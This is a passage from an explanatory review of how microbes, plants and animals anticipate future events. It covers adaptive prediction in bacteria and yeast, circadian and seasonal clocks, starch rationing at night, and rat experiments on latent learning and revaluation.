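The Weizmann account compares this with Pavlov's dogs, which gradually stopped salivating at the bell when food no longer followed it. The results look alike, but each dog changed its own response, while no bacterium in Dekel's cultures had to. A cell that inherits the link will switch on its maltose genes each time it meets lactose, even if maltose never follows, and will normally pass the link on to its daughters. The population changes because a few cells carry mutations that break the link, and these cells divide a little faster because they don't use resources making unneeded proteins.

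For example, suppose that one cell in a million lacks the link, and that such cells leave 5% more descendants per generation than the others. They will be as numerous as the others after about 283 generations, because 1.05 multiplied by itself 283 times is roughly a million. At that point the average response of the culture has halved, though each cell has either the whole link or none of it. Someone who measured only the whole culture would see the response fade smoothly, much like the dog's, as the population unlearned the association without any single cell doing so.

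Brunke and Hube consider associative learning within a single cell's lifetime feasible but still mostly hypothetical, and none of the *E. coli* and yeast experiments described here depends on it.

### When early preparation pays

Early preparation uses materials and energy that the cell could have spent on growth. The condition for worthwhile preparation, p × B > (1 − p) × L, becomes simpler if the cost counts every time the cue appears. Let c be that cost, and b the benefit of being ready before subtracting it. Preparation then pays on average when

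p × b > c

If b is 10 and c is 3, a cue that is right 80% of the time gives an average net gain of 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5. A cue that is right 10% of the time gives 0.1 × 10 − 3 = −2, a net loss. The break-even point is 30%. In Dekel's cultures p had fallen to zero, so the cells with the link had a net loss of c.

Brunke and Hube call it a false positive when a microbe prepares for something that does not come, and a false negative when it fails to prepare for something that does. The two errors have different consequences, and *A mathematical model for adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell and Pilpel, 2011) models the trade-off between them more fully. Brunke and Hube draw two results from this modelling. When preparation involves many genes and therefore uses more of the cell's resources, it is more likely to evolve for stresses that a cue predicts well than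 for coming improvements in growing conditions, and the cell may do best with a partial response. The first result makes sense because a cell unprepared for a new sugar loses some growing time, while a cell unprepared for a poison may die.

The model of Mahilkar and colleagues helps to explain why a partial response can be best. In their equations, the benefit of the protein levels off as it accumulates, but its cost keeps rising in proportion to the amount. With the probability p added, the average net gain from making an amount x in advance is

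p × E × x / (x + K) − a × x

where E is the largest possible benefit, K is the amount of protein that gives half of it, and a is the cost of each unit. The gain is greatest when

x = √(p × E × K / a) − K

When E is 10 and both K and a are 1, the best amount is 2 if p is 0.9, 1 if p is 0.4, and 0 if p is 0.1. A population could therefore evolve a weaker response to a less reliable cue. The partial activation of the maltose genes by lactose is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it, because we can't tell from these experiments what the best amount would have been.

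In the model, which regulators should control the gene also depends on how long the protein lasts. If it breaks down slowly, most of what the cell makes early is still there when the outcome arrives, so only the cue's regulator should control the gene. If it breaks down quickly, early production is wasted, and only the outcome's regulator should control the gene. Control by both regulators is best at intermediate breakdown rates, and this range widens as the benefit of the protein grows.

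Wang, Atolia and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, measured the cost and the benefit directly in baker's yeast. When yeast has both glucose and galactose, it uses the glucose first, often pauses, and then grows on the galactose. Among 43 natural strains, the pause lasted between 0 and 9 hours. Strains with short pauses started switching on their galactose genes earlier than the others, but did not switch them on faster. The strain BC187 started about 3 hours before the glucose ran out, while YJM978 started 1.7 hours after.

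Wang and colleagues then grew these two strains together. While glucose was running low, BC187 grew more slowly than YJM978 by 0.17 doublings per hour. Once the glucose was gone, BC187 grew faster by 0.38 doublings per hour until YJM978 caught up in its use of galactose. At these rates, about 27 minutes of the later advantage makes up for each hour of early preparation. To check that the galactose genes were responsible, they engineered a laboratory strain to switch on those genes in response to a hormone that otherwise does nothing in yeast. The engineered cells grew more slowly on glucose when they received the hormone, but did better after a sudden move to galactose.

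BC187 turns on its galactose genes in response to the current mixture of sugars, without tracking how fast the glucose is falling. When Wang and colleagues held the sugars constant at the levels found shortly before glucose runs out, the strain turned these genes nearly full on and grew at 0.51 doublings per hour, compared with 0.62 at the same low glucose level without galactose. In a flask where glucose is steadily disappearing, this response prepares the strain to use galactose. If a little glucose always remained, the slower growth would continue indefinitely.

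### Crosstalk, stress and shared damage

Many microbes switch on genes for one condition when they meet another, but not every such response is necessarily a prediction. Brunke and Hube collect examples from microbes that cause disease. One dangerous strain of *E. coli* turns on genes for gathering iron when it meets bile, whatever the iron level. Bile is abundant in the small intestine, where the host keeps iron scarce. The fungus *Candida albicans* strengthens its defences against oxidative damage at glucose levels like those in blood, where immune cells may attack it. Late in an infection, the cholera bacterium turns on genes for breaking down chitin, which it will find in crustaceans once it leaves the body. Brunke and Hube add that digesting chitin may also help the bacterium compete with fungi in the gut. If so, the genes are already useful during the infection, which weakens the case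 for prediction.

The simplest alternative explanation to prediction is accidental crosstalk. Regulators often bind to DNA sites other than their own, so lactose might switch on maltose genes only because a regulator happens to bind there. The fact that maltose doesn't switch on lactose genes in return does little to exclude this. An accidental connection would often run one way too, because a regulator binding to a second set of genes doesn't make that set's own regulator bind to the first. About half of these accidental connections would match the order of the sugars in the gut by chance.

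The growth measurements are stronger evidence. The link faded in cultures exposed only to lactose, so it probably has some drawback, and selection would tend to remove a harmful accident in the wild too unless it also brought some benefit. Cells that had already been exposed to the first sugar grew better, which is plausibly that benefit. The link may still have begun as crosstalk that selection kept and strengthened because it turned out to be useful.

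The response may also have faded for another reason. In *Toward a Functional Genetics of Adaptation*, a review of laboratory evolution experiments, Kassen (2026) notes that populations often adapt to life in a flask through mutations in genes that control many others. These mutations have many side effects, and the loss of a response could be one of them even if the response itself was not harmful. The best control would be a population that evolves in the same laboratory for the same time with the natural order intact. Tagkopoulos and colleagues compared their evolved bacteria with the parent strain, which cannot rule out a side effect. But the large growth gain just after the oxygen rose, when the old response would do the most harm, makes a side effect less likely in their case.

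Researchers can also test whether anticipatory links are accidental by surveying many of them. Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, chose six sugars and a fatty acid, all carbon sources that change in abundance along the intestine. They mapped the anticipatory responses that the order in the gut should favour, then grew *E. coli* on each source to see which genes it switched on. The results matched 67% of the expected anticipatory responses. The map was rough, because data on the gut were sparse and Rai and colleagues sometimes had to use enzyme amounts or activity as a stand-in for sugar amounts. It is also hard to judge the 67% without knowing how many matches chance would produce. Couce (2024), in *Regulatory networks may evolve to favor adaptive foresight*, raises a similar question about yeast mutations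 that improve two successive phases of growth at once, arguing that biologists need to estimate how often the rewiring of gene networks would produce such useful combinations by chance. Rai and colleagues did include a category for random responses, but it held only three cases.

Galactose is plentiful early in the intestine and maltose late, so bacteria that anticipate maltose should switch on their maltose genes in response to galactose. Instead, galactose turns those genes down. Rai and colleagues exposed the bacteria to a chemical that causes mutations throughout the genome, screened 455 colonies, and found mutants in which galactose did switch on the maltose genes. They traced the change to particular mutations in three of these mutants, and repairing the mutations restored the original response. When the mutants competed with the parent strain in galactose and maltose, their fitness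 was 12 to 20% lower. Rai and colleagues concluded that the link can easily arise but does more harm than good. This would explain why the link is absent, but the chemical may also have caused other harmful mutations in the mutants. Comparing them with the repaired strains instead of the parent would have isolated the effect of the link.

The second alternative explanation is a general stress response. Many cells have a common set of protective genes that they switch on under almost any threat, and a yeast cell exposed to heat might be switching on all of them. If so, the later stresses should also switch on the genes for the earlier one, but Mitchell and colleagues did not find this. For *E. coli*, the weak correlations with ultraviolet light and osmotic stress count against this explanation. It is also unlikely to explain the response to lactose, because lactose is a food.

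Shared damage is harder to rule out. If heat and alcohol harm the same parts of a cell, repairs made after heat will also protect against alcohol, even if the cell has not evolved to anticipate it. Protection from shared damage should usually work in both directions, so the one-way protection in yeast is evidence against this explanation. That evidence is not decisive, because heat could cause all the damage that alcohol does and more, and so prepare a cell for alcohol more fully than alcohol would prepare it for heat. The sugar experiments avoid this problem, unlike those with yeast under stress, because they use a harmless cue.

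### Evolving a new link

Another way to test the objections is to start with cells that lack a link between a cue and an outcome and see whether one evolves only when the cue predicts the outcome. Mahilkar and colleagues chose the sugar rhamnose as the cue. Based on their model, they expected anticipation to evolve most readily when being unprepared is very harmful, so they chose paraquat, a weedkiller that causes oxidative damage, as the outcome. They knew of no direct regulatory connection between the two.

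Mahilkar and colleagues moved three populations of *E. coli* between rhamnose and paraquat every 12 hours, diluting each culture a hundredfold each time. The cells divided six or seven times in each period, so 850 generations took about two months. Three control populations were exposed only to rhamnose and another three only to paraquat. To test for anticipation, the researchers grew cells from each population with or without rhamnose and then transferred them to paraquat. At 300 generations, earlier growth in rhamnose made no difference. At 600 generations it helped two of the three alternating populations, and by 850 it helped all three. It did not help the control populations at any stage.

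The cells' defences changed in the same way. In all three alternating populations, rhamnose alone partially switched on the gene for SoxS, a protein that helps to switch on protection against oxidative damage, and the gene came on faster when paraquat followed. Rhamnose had no such effect in the ancestor or in the controls. Since the paraquat-only controls lacked this response, the link did not come simply from adapting to the poison. General adaptation to the laboratory does not explain it either, since the controls had adapted for just as long.

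With only three populations per condition, Mahilkar and colleagues marked some differences in growth as significant at p-values as high as 0.15, though biologists usually require 0.05 or less. Their thresholds for the SoxS measurements were much stricter. Because the conditions alternated, rhamnose followed paraquat as regularly as paraquat followed rhamnose, so the experiment had no one-way order to test. The mechanism is also unclear. None of the populations had mutations in the DNA regions that hold the regulators specific to rhamnose or to SoxS. Each had its own set of mutations elsewhere, several of them in genes that affect many others, which fits the pattern that Kassen describes. The simple diagram, in which one regulator gains control of one new gene, may therefore be too simple to explain these results.

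Yeast can evolve a new link between a cue and what follows it even faster. *Adaptive Prediction Emerges Over Short Evolutionary Time Scales* describes an experiment that exposed yeast populations to caffeine and then to a sublethal dose of 5-FOA, a toxin that harms cells able to make their own uracil, one of the building blocks of RNA. Mutants that lose this ability resist the toxin whether or not caffeine comes first. To remove such mutants, the experiment included periods in which the yeast had to make its own uracil. Within 50 to 150 generations, the yeast evolved to prepare for the toxin when exposed to caffeine.

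Without that precaution, permanent resistance might well have evolved, as it did when bacteria were exposed to an antibiotic. *Drug delivery dynamics dictate evolution of bacterial antibiotic responses* reports an experiment with *E. coli* that could switch on a pump to expel the antibiotic tetracycline. When the drug came periodically in large, sudden doses, every population evolved mutations that broke the pump's off switch, so the cells made the pump all the time. A model of the response suggested that the doses arrived too quickly for cells that waited to detect them. The experiment supplied no earlier cue that cells could use to prepare. A cell that is always ready uses resources on its defences even between doses, whereas adaptive prediction limits that use to the times when a cue has appeared, which works only where the cue is reliable and comes early enough for the cell to build its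 defences.

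## Circadian and seasonal preparation by internal clocks

A bacterium that prepares for maltose when it encounters lactose needs to encounter lactose each time. An organism with an internal clock can prepare for events that recur regularly, such as sunrise, many hours after its last cue. Thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a weed that biologists use as a model species, makes starch in daylight and lives on it at night. By dawn it has used about 95% of the starch, although it has had no light cue for hours.

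### How a clock keeps time

A circadian clock is a process inside an organism that repeats about every 24 hours. Jabbur and Johnson (2025), in *Could photoperiodic responses have evolved before the emergence of circadian clocks?*, give it three defining properties. The clock keeps cycling when outside cues stop, which biologists call free-running. Regular outside changes, such as light and dark, can synchronize it with the day. Its period stays close to 24 hours when the temperature changes, within limits.

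The best-understood circadian clock belongs to *Synechococcus elongatus*, a photosynthetic cyanobacterium. The clock's three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC, interact so that KaiC gains and then loses phosphate groups over about 24 hours. Quanta Magazine's *Even a Single Bacterial Cell Can Sense the Seasons Changing* (2024) reports that this cycle also runs in a test tube, without a cell. In a living cell, the clock controls when genes are active. According to *The cyanobacterial circadian clock follows midday in vivo and in vitro*, the activity of most genes rises and falls over about 24 hours even in constant light, and usually peaks near what would be dawn or dusk.

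In constant light, with no dawn to detect, a cell can still turn on its morning genes because the current stage of its internal cycle triggers them. Earlier dawns set that stage. This response fits the definition of implicit anticipation, though theorists disagree about whether the cycle itself counts as a model of the day.

Few clocks keep exactly 24 hours on their own, so light has to correct them. If a clock has a free-running period of τ hours and the cycle outside lasts T hours, the two stay in step only if light moves the clock by the difference in every cycle:

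correction per cycle = τ − T

Light must move a clock forward each day if its free-running period is longer than 24 hours, and hold it back if the period is shorter. A 25-hour clock, for example, has to move forward by one hour a day. The effect of light depends on the stage of the cycle at which it falls, so the clock settles at whatever timing gives the right correction. Clocks with different free-running periods need different corrections, so they settle at different timings. As a result, an organism can be as regular as its neighbours but consistently earlier or later.

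### Clocks and hourglasses

An organism could also measure time with something like an hourglass. For example, dusk might start the build-up of a substance, and the cell would respond when the substance reached a threshold. The process runs once and does not restart until the next dusk. According to Jabbur and Johnson, the bacterium *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, which has KaiB and KaiC but no KaiA, appears to keep time this way.

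On ordinary days, an hourglass and a clock can produce identical behaviour. Suppose that nights last 12 hours and that an hourglass triggers preparation for dawn 11 hours after dusk. A clock with a free-running period of 25 hours also triggers preparation one hour before dawn. After one dusk, an experimenter leaves the lights off permanently. Both organisms prepare an hour before the first missing dawn. The hourglass organism never prepares again, because no new dusk starts the process. The clock organism prepares again 25 hours later, just as the second dawn is due, then an hour after the third is due and two hours after the fourth. A clock can therefore keep preparation close to the right time when a few cues are missing, but its error grows until light corrects it.

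An hourglass also mistimes preparation when the length of the night changes. If it starts at dusk and runs for 11 hours, a 9-hour night means it triggers preparation 2 hours after sunrise. An hourglass that started at dawn and ran for 23 hours would avoid this problem, because successive dawns are about 24 hours apart whatever the length of the night. Its timing would match a clock's until a dawn signal was absent or a false one restarted it.

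It is not obvious why so many organisms have clocks that can free-run, or keep cycling without external cues, since almost every natural day has a dawn. Jabbur and Johnson point out that an hourglass timer, which must be restarted each day, would be enough to keep light-sensitive processes in the night if day length never changed. They cite mathematical models in which selection favours a self-sustaining cycle only when day length and other conditions vary.

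### Competition between strains

A clock might also persist without being useful. In *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution*, Jabbur, Dani and colleagues (2024) warn against assuming that a widespread trait must be advantageous. They regard competition over several generations as the most rigorous test, and Ouyang, Andersson and colleagues (1998) applied it to clocks in *Resonating circadian clocks enhance fitness in cyanobacteria*.

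Ouyang and colleagues used *S. elongatus* strains with clock-gene mutations that gave free-running periods of about 22 or 30 hours, compared with about 25 hours in the wild type. Grown separately, the strains multiplied at about the same rate. The researchers mixed two strains in roughly equal amounts, grew them under a regular light-dark cycle, and diluted the culture at intervals to keep it growing. Every cycle was half light and half dark, so the cells received the same total light over time whatever the cycle length. The table gives the correction each strain's clock would need, in hours per cycle, and the strain that took over.

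| Light cycle | 22-hour strain | Wild type (25 hours) | 30-hour strain | Strain that took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 hours light, 11 dark | 0 | +3 | +8 | 22-hour |
| 12 hours light, 12 dark | −2 | +1 | +6 | Wild type |
| 15 hours light, 15 dark | −8 | −5 | 0 | 30-hour |

In each case the strain whose clock needed the smallest correction won. In constant light, neither strain displaced the other. The reversals are the most persuasive part of the result. A clock mutation might well weaken a cell in some way unrelated to timing, but a weakened strain should not beat the wild type when the light cycle suits it. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because it takes very long for one of two equally fit strains to take over a large mixed population by chance, and the winner would not depend on the light cycle.

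These competitions show that a well-timed clock is better than a badly timed one, but not that a clock is better than none. Researchers therefore also grew the wild type with a strain that had no working clock. As Jabbur, Dani and colleagues recount, the clockless strain quickly lost in cycles of 12 hours of light and 12 of dark. In constant light, it grew slightly better than the wild type. *Spectres of Clock Evolution* calls the second result unexpected, because specialists tended to assume that a clock would also help by keeping a cell's internal processes in order. The clock in *S. elongatus* apparently helps only where there is a cycle to anticipate, much as the link from lactose to maltose helps only where maltose follows lactose.

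*Mutations in the circadian cycle drive adaptive plasticity in cyanobacteria* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It reports that cyanobacteria grown in continuous light for 1,200 generations acquired mutations in circadian control that greatly increased their fitness. Jabbur, Dani and colleagues, however, describe fruit fly populations that lived in constant light for more than 600 generations and still had working clocks when researchers moved them to darkness or to a daily cycle. The clock may have other uses, or 600 generations may be too few for flies to lose it.

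It is unclear what helps the matched cells win, since the strains grew equally well alone. In *A Model for the Enhancement of Fitness in Cyanobacteria*, Gonze, Roussel and Goldbeter (2002) built a mathematical model in which the advantage comes from resonance between the internal cycle and the light cycle.

In 2005, Antony Dodd and colleagues ran a similar test on thale cress, growing mutants with short and long free-running periods under light cycles of different lengths. Plants gained more weight when the light cycle was close to their own clock's period. The researchers then planted short-period and long-period mutants side by side. Under each of two light cycles, more plants died in the strain whose clock did not match. When each strain grew alone, the clock had no consistent effect on deaths. *Circadian misalignment on submarines and other non-24-h environments* reports that normal thale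 cress also has less chlorophyll, fixes less carbon and grows less well under mismatched cycles of 10 hours of light and 10 of dark, or 14 and 14.

The plant evidence is weaker than the bacterial evidence. Dodd's competition lasted less than one generation, so it measured survival and growth but not the number of descendants. Some clock mutants also grew faster in a 24-hour cycle than in one matching their own period, probably because plant clock genes control many other genes.

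Results in animals are mixed. Among mice in outdoor enclosures, a mutation that shortens the free-running period fell in frequency from 0.5 to 0.2 over 14 months. In another enclosure experiment, a clock mutation that weakens the rhythm was about as common at the end as at the start. In fruit flies, long-period mutants did better under longer days, but short-period mutants did no better under shorter ones.

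### Short days before the cold

Day length is a good cue for the coming season because the Earth warms and cools slowly. According to Jabbur and Johnson, the shortest day comes about one month before the coldest air and two months before the coldest water. Many plants and animals use day length to time flowering, migration or hibernation, an ability called photoperiodism. In most of them a circadian clock seems to measure the length of the day or night.

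The bacterium *S. elongatus* can use day length to prepare for cold. In *Bacteria can anticipate the seasons*, Jabbur, Bratton and Johnson (2024) kept cells at 30 °C for eight days with 8, 12 or 16 hours of light a day, then put them in ice-cold conditions and counted the survivors. Cells from the 8-hour days survived at two to three times the rate of the others, although they had never been exposed to cold. Few biologists had expected to find this ability in bacteria, because a cell that divides every five or six hours does not live long enough to experience a change of season.

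To check whether the cells were responding to the amount of light rather than its duration, the researchers repeated the test at half and at twice the usual brightness. Cells from short days did better than those from long days each time. Cells without the three Kai genes survived equally well whatever the day length. These cells could still prepare for cold, since a day of mild cold at 20 °C improved their resistance, but short days did not have this effect.

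Part of the preparation happens in the cell membrane, which stiffens in the cold. Cells that had short days and then one day at 20 °C held more desaturated lipids, fatty molecules that keep the membrane fluid. Short days also changed the activity of about a quarter of the cell's genes. Some of these changes may make the cells hardier in general, because many of the same genes respond to salt as well as to cold. Jabbur, Bratton and Johnson suggest that the seasonal response evolved from older stress responses.

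One short day had no effect, and the full response took at least four short days. The cells divided about three times over four days, so the cells exposed to the ice were great-granddaughters of those that experienced the first short day. Some record of day length must therefore pass from mother to daughter, but researchers do not know what it is. The benefit also makes more sense for a lineage than for a single cell, as in the microbes that evolved adaptive prediction.

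This response does not depend on an internal annual clock. The cells' advantage was no longer statistically significant 24 hours after the researchers moved them from short days to constant light. The daily clock can run without a cue, but preparation for winter apparently requires continued exposure to short days. The response resembles the link between warmth and low oxygen in *E. coli*, except that the cue is a length of time, which the cell seems to need a clock to measure. Jabbur told Quanta Magazine that the clock appears necessary for the response but may not encode day length.

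The experiment measured survival in one species after a sudden drop from 30 °C, and no one has yet run a competition over a simulated year to test whether the preparation is beneficial overall. If the response is common, it could become harmful as the climate warms, because a given day length will no longer correspond to the same temperature. Bacteria may evolve quickly enough to adjust, but slower-breeding organisms that cannot move may keep preparing at the wrong time.

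Jabbur and Johnson used the finding to question the usual view that daily clocks came before seasonal responses. In their scenario, an early photosynthetic cell stored energy by day and set its night-time activity by the size of the store. A short day would leave a small store, so the same mechanism could have served as a rough hourglass timer for the season. But a cloudy summer day would leave as little energy as a short winter one, and the resulting mistakes could have favoured cells with an internal cycle that did not depend on the day's sunshine. Jabbur and Johnson call this speculative and propose checking whether bacteria without self-sustaining clocks, such as *Rhodobacter*, respond to day length.

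### Making starch last until dawn

Thale cress faces a problem that a clock cannot solve alone. A leaf that uses its starch too quickly starves before dawn, and one that uses it too slowly wastes material it could have spent on growth. The right rate depends both on the time and on the amount of starch. Scialdone, Mugford and colleagues (2013), in *Arabidopsis plants perform arithmetic division to prevent starvation at night*, argue that the plant sets it like this:

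rate of use = starch left / hours to expected dawn

The expected dawn is the time of the next sunrise according to the plant's clock, which earlier days have set. Suppose a plant makes 1 unit of starch an hour in the light and is used to 12-hour days and nights. At dusk it has 12 units and 12 hours until the expected dawn, so it uses 1 unit an hour. If darkness falls after 8 hours, it has 8 units for 16 hours and uses 0.5 units an hour. If the light lasts 16 hours, it has 16 units for 8 hours and uses 2 units an hour.

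Repeating the division all night leaves the rate unchanged. Four hours into the normal night, 8 units and 8 hours remain, and the answer is still 1. More generally, if darkness begins at time t₀ with an amount S₀ of starch, and the expected dawn is at time D, the rule gives

S(t) = S₀ × (D − t) / (D − t₀)

which is a straight line that reaches zero at dawn.

Scialdone and colleagues grew thale cress in 12 hours of light and 12 of dark, then measured its starch when darkness came 8, 12 or 16 hours after dawn. In every case the starch fell roughly linearly and was almost gone by the expected dawn. The same happened when they dimmed the light for a day, which halved the starch at dusk. The grass *Brachypodium*, whose lineage split from that of thale cress at least 140 million years ago, also coped with an early night.

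These results alone could come from an hourglass timer started at dawn. The evidence for a clock comes partly from a mutant whose free-running period is shorter than 24 hours. In a normal cycle, this mutant runs out of starch about 21 hours after dawn. When darkness came early, it slowed its use of starch and again ran out at about 21 hours. It adjusted correctly for the amount of starch, but timed its use for a dawn three hours too early.

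Scialdone and colleagues also interrupted the night with five hours of light, from 14 to 19 hours after dawn. By the end of this period the plants had about as much starch as at dusk, but only 5 hours remained until the next dawn. On the invented scale, using 12 units in 5 hours requires a rate of 2.4 instead of 1. The plants did use starch significantly faster after the interruption than before it. An hourglass that restarted whenever the lights came on would have placed the next dawn 24 hours after hour 14, leaving 19 hours and slowing the rate to about 0.6. Measurements of a clock gene confirmed that the extra light had not reset the clock. The plant therefore adjusts its rate during the night rather than fixing it at dusk.

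A leaf can divide without doing anything like written arithmetic, because a chemical reaction can run at a rate proportional to one quantity and inversely proportional to another. Scialdone and colleagues propose two molecules, S and T. The amount of S is proportional to the starch in the leaf. In their first model, the clock keeps the amount of T proportional to the hours left before dawn. S sticks to the surface of the starch grains, where it allows enzymes to break the starch down, and T pulls S off again. The amount of S on the surface is then proportional to

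S / (1 + k × T)

where k measures how strongly T removes S. While k × T is much larger than 1, this is nearly proportional to S divided by T. In the second model, T rises through the night in proportion to 1 divided by the hours left, and starch breaks down only where S and T join, so the reaction multiplies the two amounts and gets the same answer.

The chemistry would also explain why plants used to 12-hour days use their starch too quickly if darkness falls 6 hours after dawn. In the first model, T has to climb from zero each morning before it can start to fall. Suppose it climbs steadily and reaches the correct value of 16 at hour 8. At hour 6 it is only 12, although the next dawn is 18 hours away. A plant with 6 units of starch therefore starts the night using 0.5 units an hour instead of 0.33. After several days of early dusk, plants can cope with as little as 4 hours of light, which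 would require T to climb faster in the morning.

The two models fit the data equally well, and S and T remain hypothetical. To look for where they might act, the researchers gave an early night to six mutants, each lacking one protein involved in breaking down starch. Five adjusted their breakdown rates roughly as normal plants do. The sixth, which lacked PWD, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to the surface of the starch, did not adjust. PWD is therefore a plausible point where the plant combines time with starch content, though the experiment did not identify what carries either signal. Two years later, Scialdone and Howard (2015), in *How plants manage food reserves at night*, still treated the mechanism as an open question.

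### A slime mould's rhythm

Evolution has had billions of years to fit circadian clocks to the length of the day, but Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues reported in 2008 that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* could pick up an arbitrary rhythm within hours. In its crawling stage, this organism is one giant cell with many nuclei. The researchers gave it three bursts of dry air, an hour apart, and it slowed down at each one. They then kept the air moist, but the mould often slowed down anyway when the fourth burst would have come.

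Saigusa and colleagues explained this with a physical model that has no separate store of past events. The cell contains many chemical oscillations with different periods, normally out of step. Regular bursts of dry air bring into step the oscillations whose periods are close to the interval between bursts. When the bursts stop, these oscillations stay in step for a while, and their combined effect slows the mould when the next burst would have come. They gradually drift apart, and the response fades. The model shows that known kinds of chemistry could produce the behaviour, but not that they do so in the mould. If the model is right, the cell has acquired an interval in its own lifetime without learning anything about dry air, and the same oscillations would fall into step with any other regular disturbance that affected them.

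### Timing without alternatives

A pathway from heat to genes is idle until heat arrives, but a clock keeps changing through constant darkness. An organism can therefore use its clock to prepare many hours after the last cue, and can combine the clock's state with a second quantity, as thale cress seems to do with starch. Neither ability involves comparing actions. When dusk comes at hour 8, the leaf uses 0.5 units of starch an hour. At its usual rate of 1 unit, it would run out 8 hours before dawn, but neither of Scialdone's models includes a step that predicts this shortage and rejects the usual rate. The reaction is slow in the first model because there is little S and plenty of T, and in the second because there is little of both.

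The clock could not supply such a comparison, because its cycle advances at the pace of the day and runs the same way however fast the leaf uses its starch. It can still predict dawn, because nothing a plant does can change when the sun rises. An animal at a fork in a path needs more than a clock to choose by looking ahead, because what it meets next depends on which way it turns.

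## Experiments that tell payoff, sensory and state anticipation apart in animals

When a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food, its behaviour suits an event that has not happened yet, but we can't tell from the press alone what produced it. The rat may have a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever. It may have stored a high value for pressing but nothing about the food. Or it may predict the food and press because it wants it. Psychologists separate these possibilities by changing something after training, such as the value of the food, and then testing the rat before it can learn about the change by pressing the lever. Even when a choice clearly fits a prediction, Butz and colleagues point out that it may come from planning at that moment or from earlier offline simulation.

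### How prediction errors build stored values

An animal often has to take several steps before a reward arrives, so a system that stores only payoffs must pass the value of the reward back to the earlier steps. It can do this by comparing its estimates at successive steps:

prediction error = reward + γ × value of the next step − value of the present step

The value of the present step then changes by α times the error. Suppose a press drops a pellet into a tray and eating the pellet is worth 10. If γ is 1, α is 0.5 and both values start at 0, the first trial raises the value of the pellet in the tray to 5 and leaves the value of pressing at 0. The second raises the pellet to 7.5 and pressing to 2.5, and the third raises them to 8.75 and 5. Both values approach 10, but the value of pressing contains no information about pellets.

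Some brain cells behave much as this rule predicts. In experiments that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reviewed in 1997, dopamine neurons fired when a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and their firing dipped if the juice did not arrive at the usual time. Because nothing happens at that moment, the dip is hard to explain unless the brain holds some estimate of the reward. The dip is weaker evidence about how the monkey chooses, because in an actor-critic system the estimate may only train the policy that chooses.

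### Latent learning

In a 1930 study, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every day, and another never did. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. Ormrod (2008) reports that once the third group began to receive food, it performed as well as, and even better than, the group that had always received it. The usual interpretation is that the rats had learned the layout during the ten days without food and used this knowledge once they had a reason to reach the end.

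The simplest payoff learner would not behave this way. After ten days without reward, all its values would still be zero. The first meal would raise only the value of the last correct turn, the second would start to raise the value of the turn before it, and the value of the first turn in the maze would not rise until the fourteenth meal. The third group's errors fell within a few runs. A payoff learner could learn faster by spreading credit for each meal over all its recent choices, but then the rats that were fed from the start should have improved as quickly as the third group.

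The comparison is imperfect because ten days in the maze can change a rat in other ways. In *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Jonson (1957) set out to test an explanation that doesn't assume the rats learned a map. Under this explanation, rats tire of blind alleys they have already explored and gain more experience of the true path than of any blind alley, so they may already prefer the right turns when food appears. Ormrod notes that the unrewarded rats improved somewhat before they received any food, which fits this explanation but would also fit a small unintended reward, such as the chance to leave the maze.

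Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected to the claims that latent learning experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary for learning and that Tolman's "cognitive map" is the only explanation. Tolman's views are harder to classify than the textbooks suggest. According to *Ambivalent Tolman* (2026), interpreting his early terms "purpose" and "expectation" through present-day cognitive psychology is anachronistic, though some of his wording makes that reading tempting. For instance, he wrote that a superior organism might represent the results of one act, then those of further acts in a chain.

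A lever-pressing experiment resembles the thirst test at the fork but avoids one of its difficulties, because rats have an innate appetite for salt and do not have to learn that it is good when they lack it. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes two groups of thirsty rats, one trained to press for water and the other for a sodium solution. The rats did not lack salt during training, so the solution's saltiness was irrelevant. When both groups were later deprived of salt, the rats trained with the sodium solution pressed more, even though pressing no longer delivered anything. A value stored during thirst could not have included the value of salt to a salt-deprived rat.

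### Revaluation

In the classic revaluation test, from 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free, whether or not they pressed. They then taught each rat to dislike one of the foods by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When they returned the rats to the lever, they delivered no food. Rats that had learned to dislike the food they had pressed for pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. Illness or a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and had learned to dislike a food.

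The experimenters give the rats no food during the test because, if a press still produced the unpleasant food, prediction errors would soon reduce the value of pressing, and a payoff learner would slow down too. A payoff learner whose value for pressing was 10 before the illness still has that value when the test starts, because it fell ill away from the lever. Its pressing declines as presses go unrewarded, but at the same rate whichever food they paired with illness.

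Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla extended the test to two actions in 1985. As Butz and Hoffmann recount, rats learned that pressing a lever brought food pellets and pulling a chain brought sugar solution, or the reverse. The experimenters then devalued one of the foods with the lever and chain absent. When the lever and chain were available again, the rats preferred the action that had led to the food they still liked. The result was similar in a version where the experimenters fed the rats one of the foods until they were full, so the effect does not depend on nausea.

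The rats may instead have associated the chain itself with sugar and avoided it once they no longer liked sugar, without expecting anything from pulling it. In 1990, Colwill and Rescorla made the outcomes depend on a signal. During noise, for example, the lever brought pellets and the chain brought sugar, and during light they swapped. The lever, the chain, the noise and the light were each paired equally often with both foods. After the experimenters devalued sugar, the rats favoured the lever during noise and the chain during light. They must have learned something about each combination of signal and action, although a sceptic could say that "lever in noise" had become a single attractive object.

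Another test makes the outcome equally likely with and without the action. For example, a press might bring a pellet with probability 0.1 in each second, and the experimenter then starts giving free pellets with probability 0.1 in each second without a press. Dolan and Dayan describe the resulting fall in pressing as a mark of goal-directed control. But a payoff learner would also eventually press less, because each free pellet would raise the value of doing other things. The speed of the fall is therefore more informative than the fall itself, which makes this test harder to interpret than revaluation.

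### Habits and the effect of overtraining

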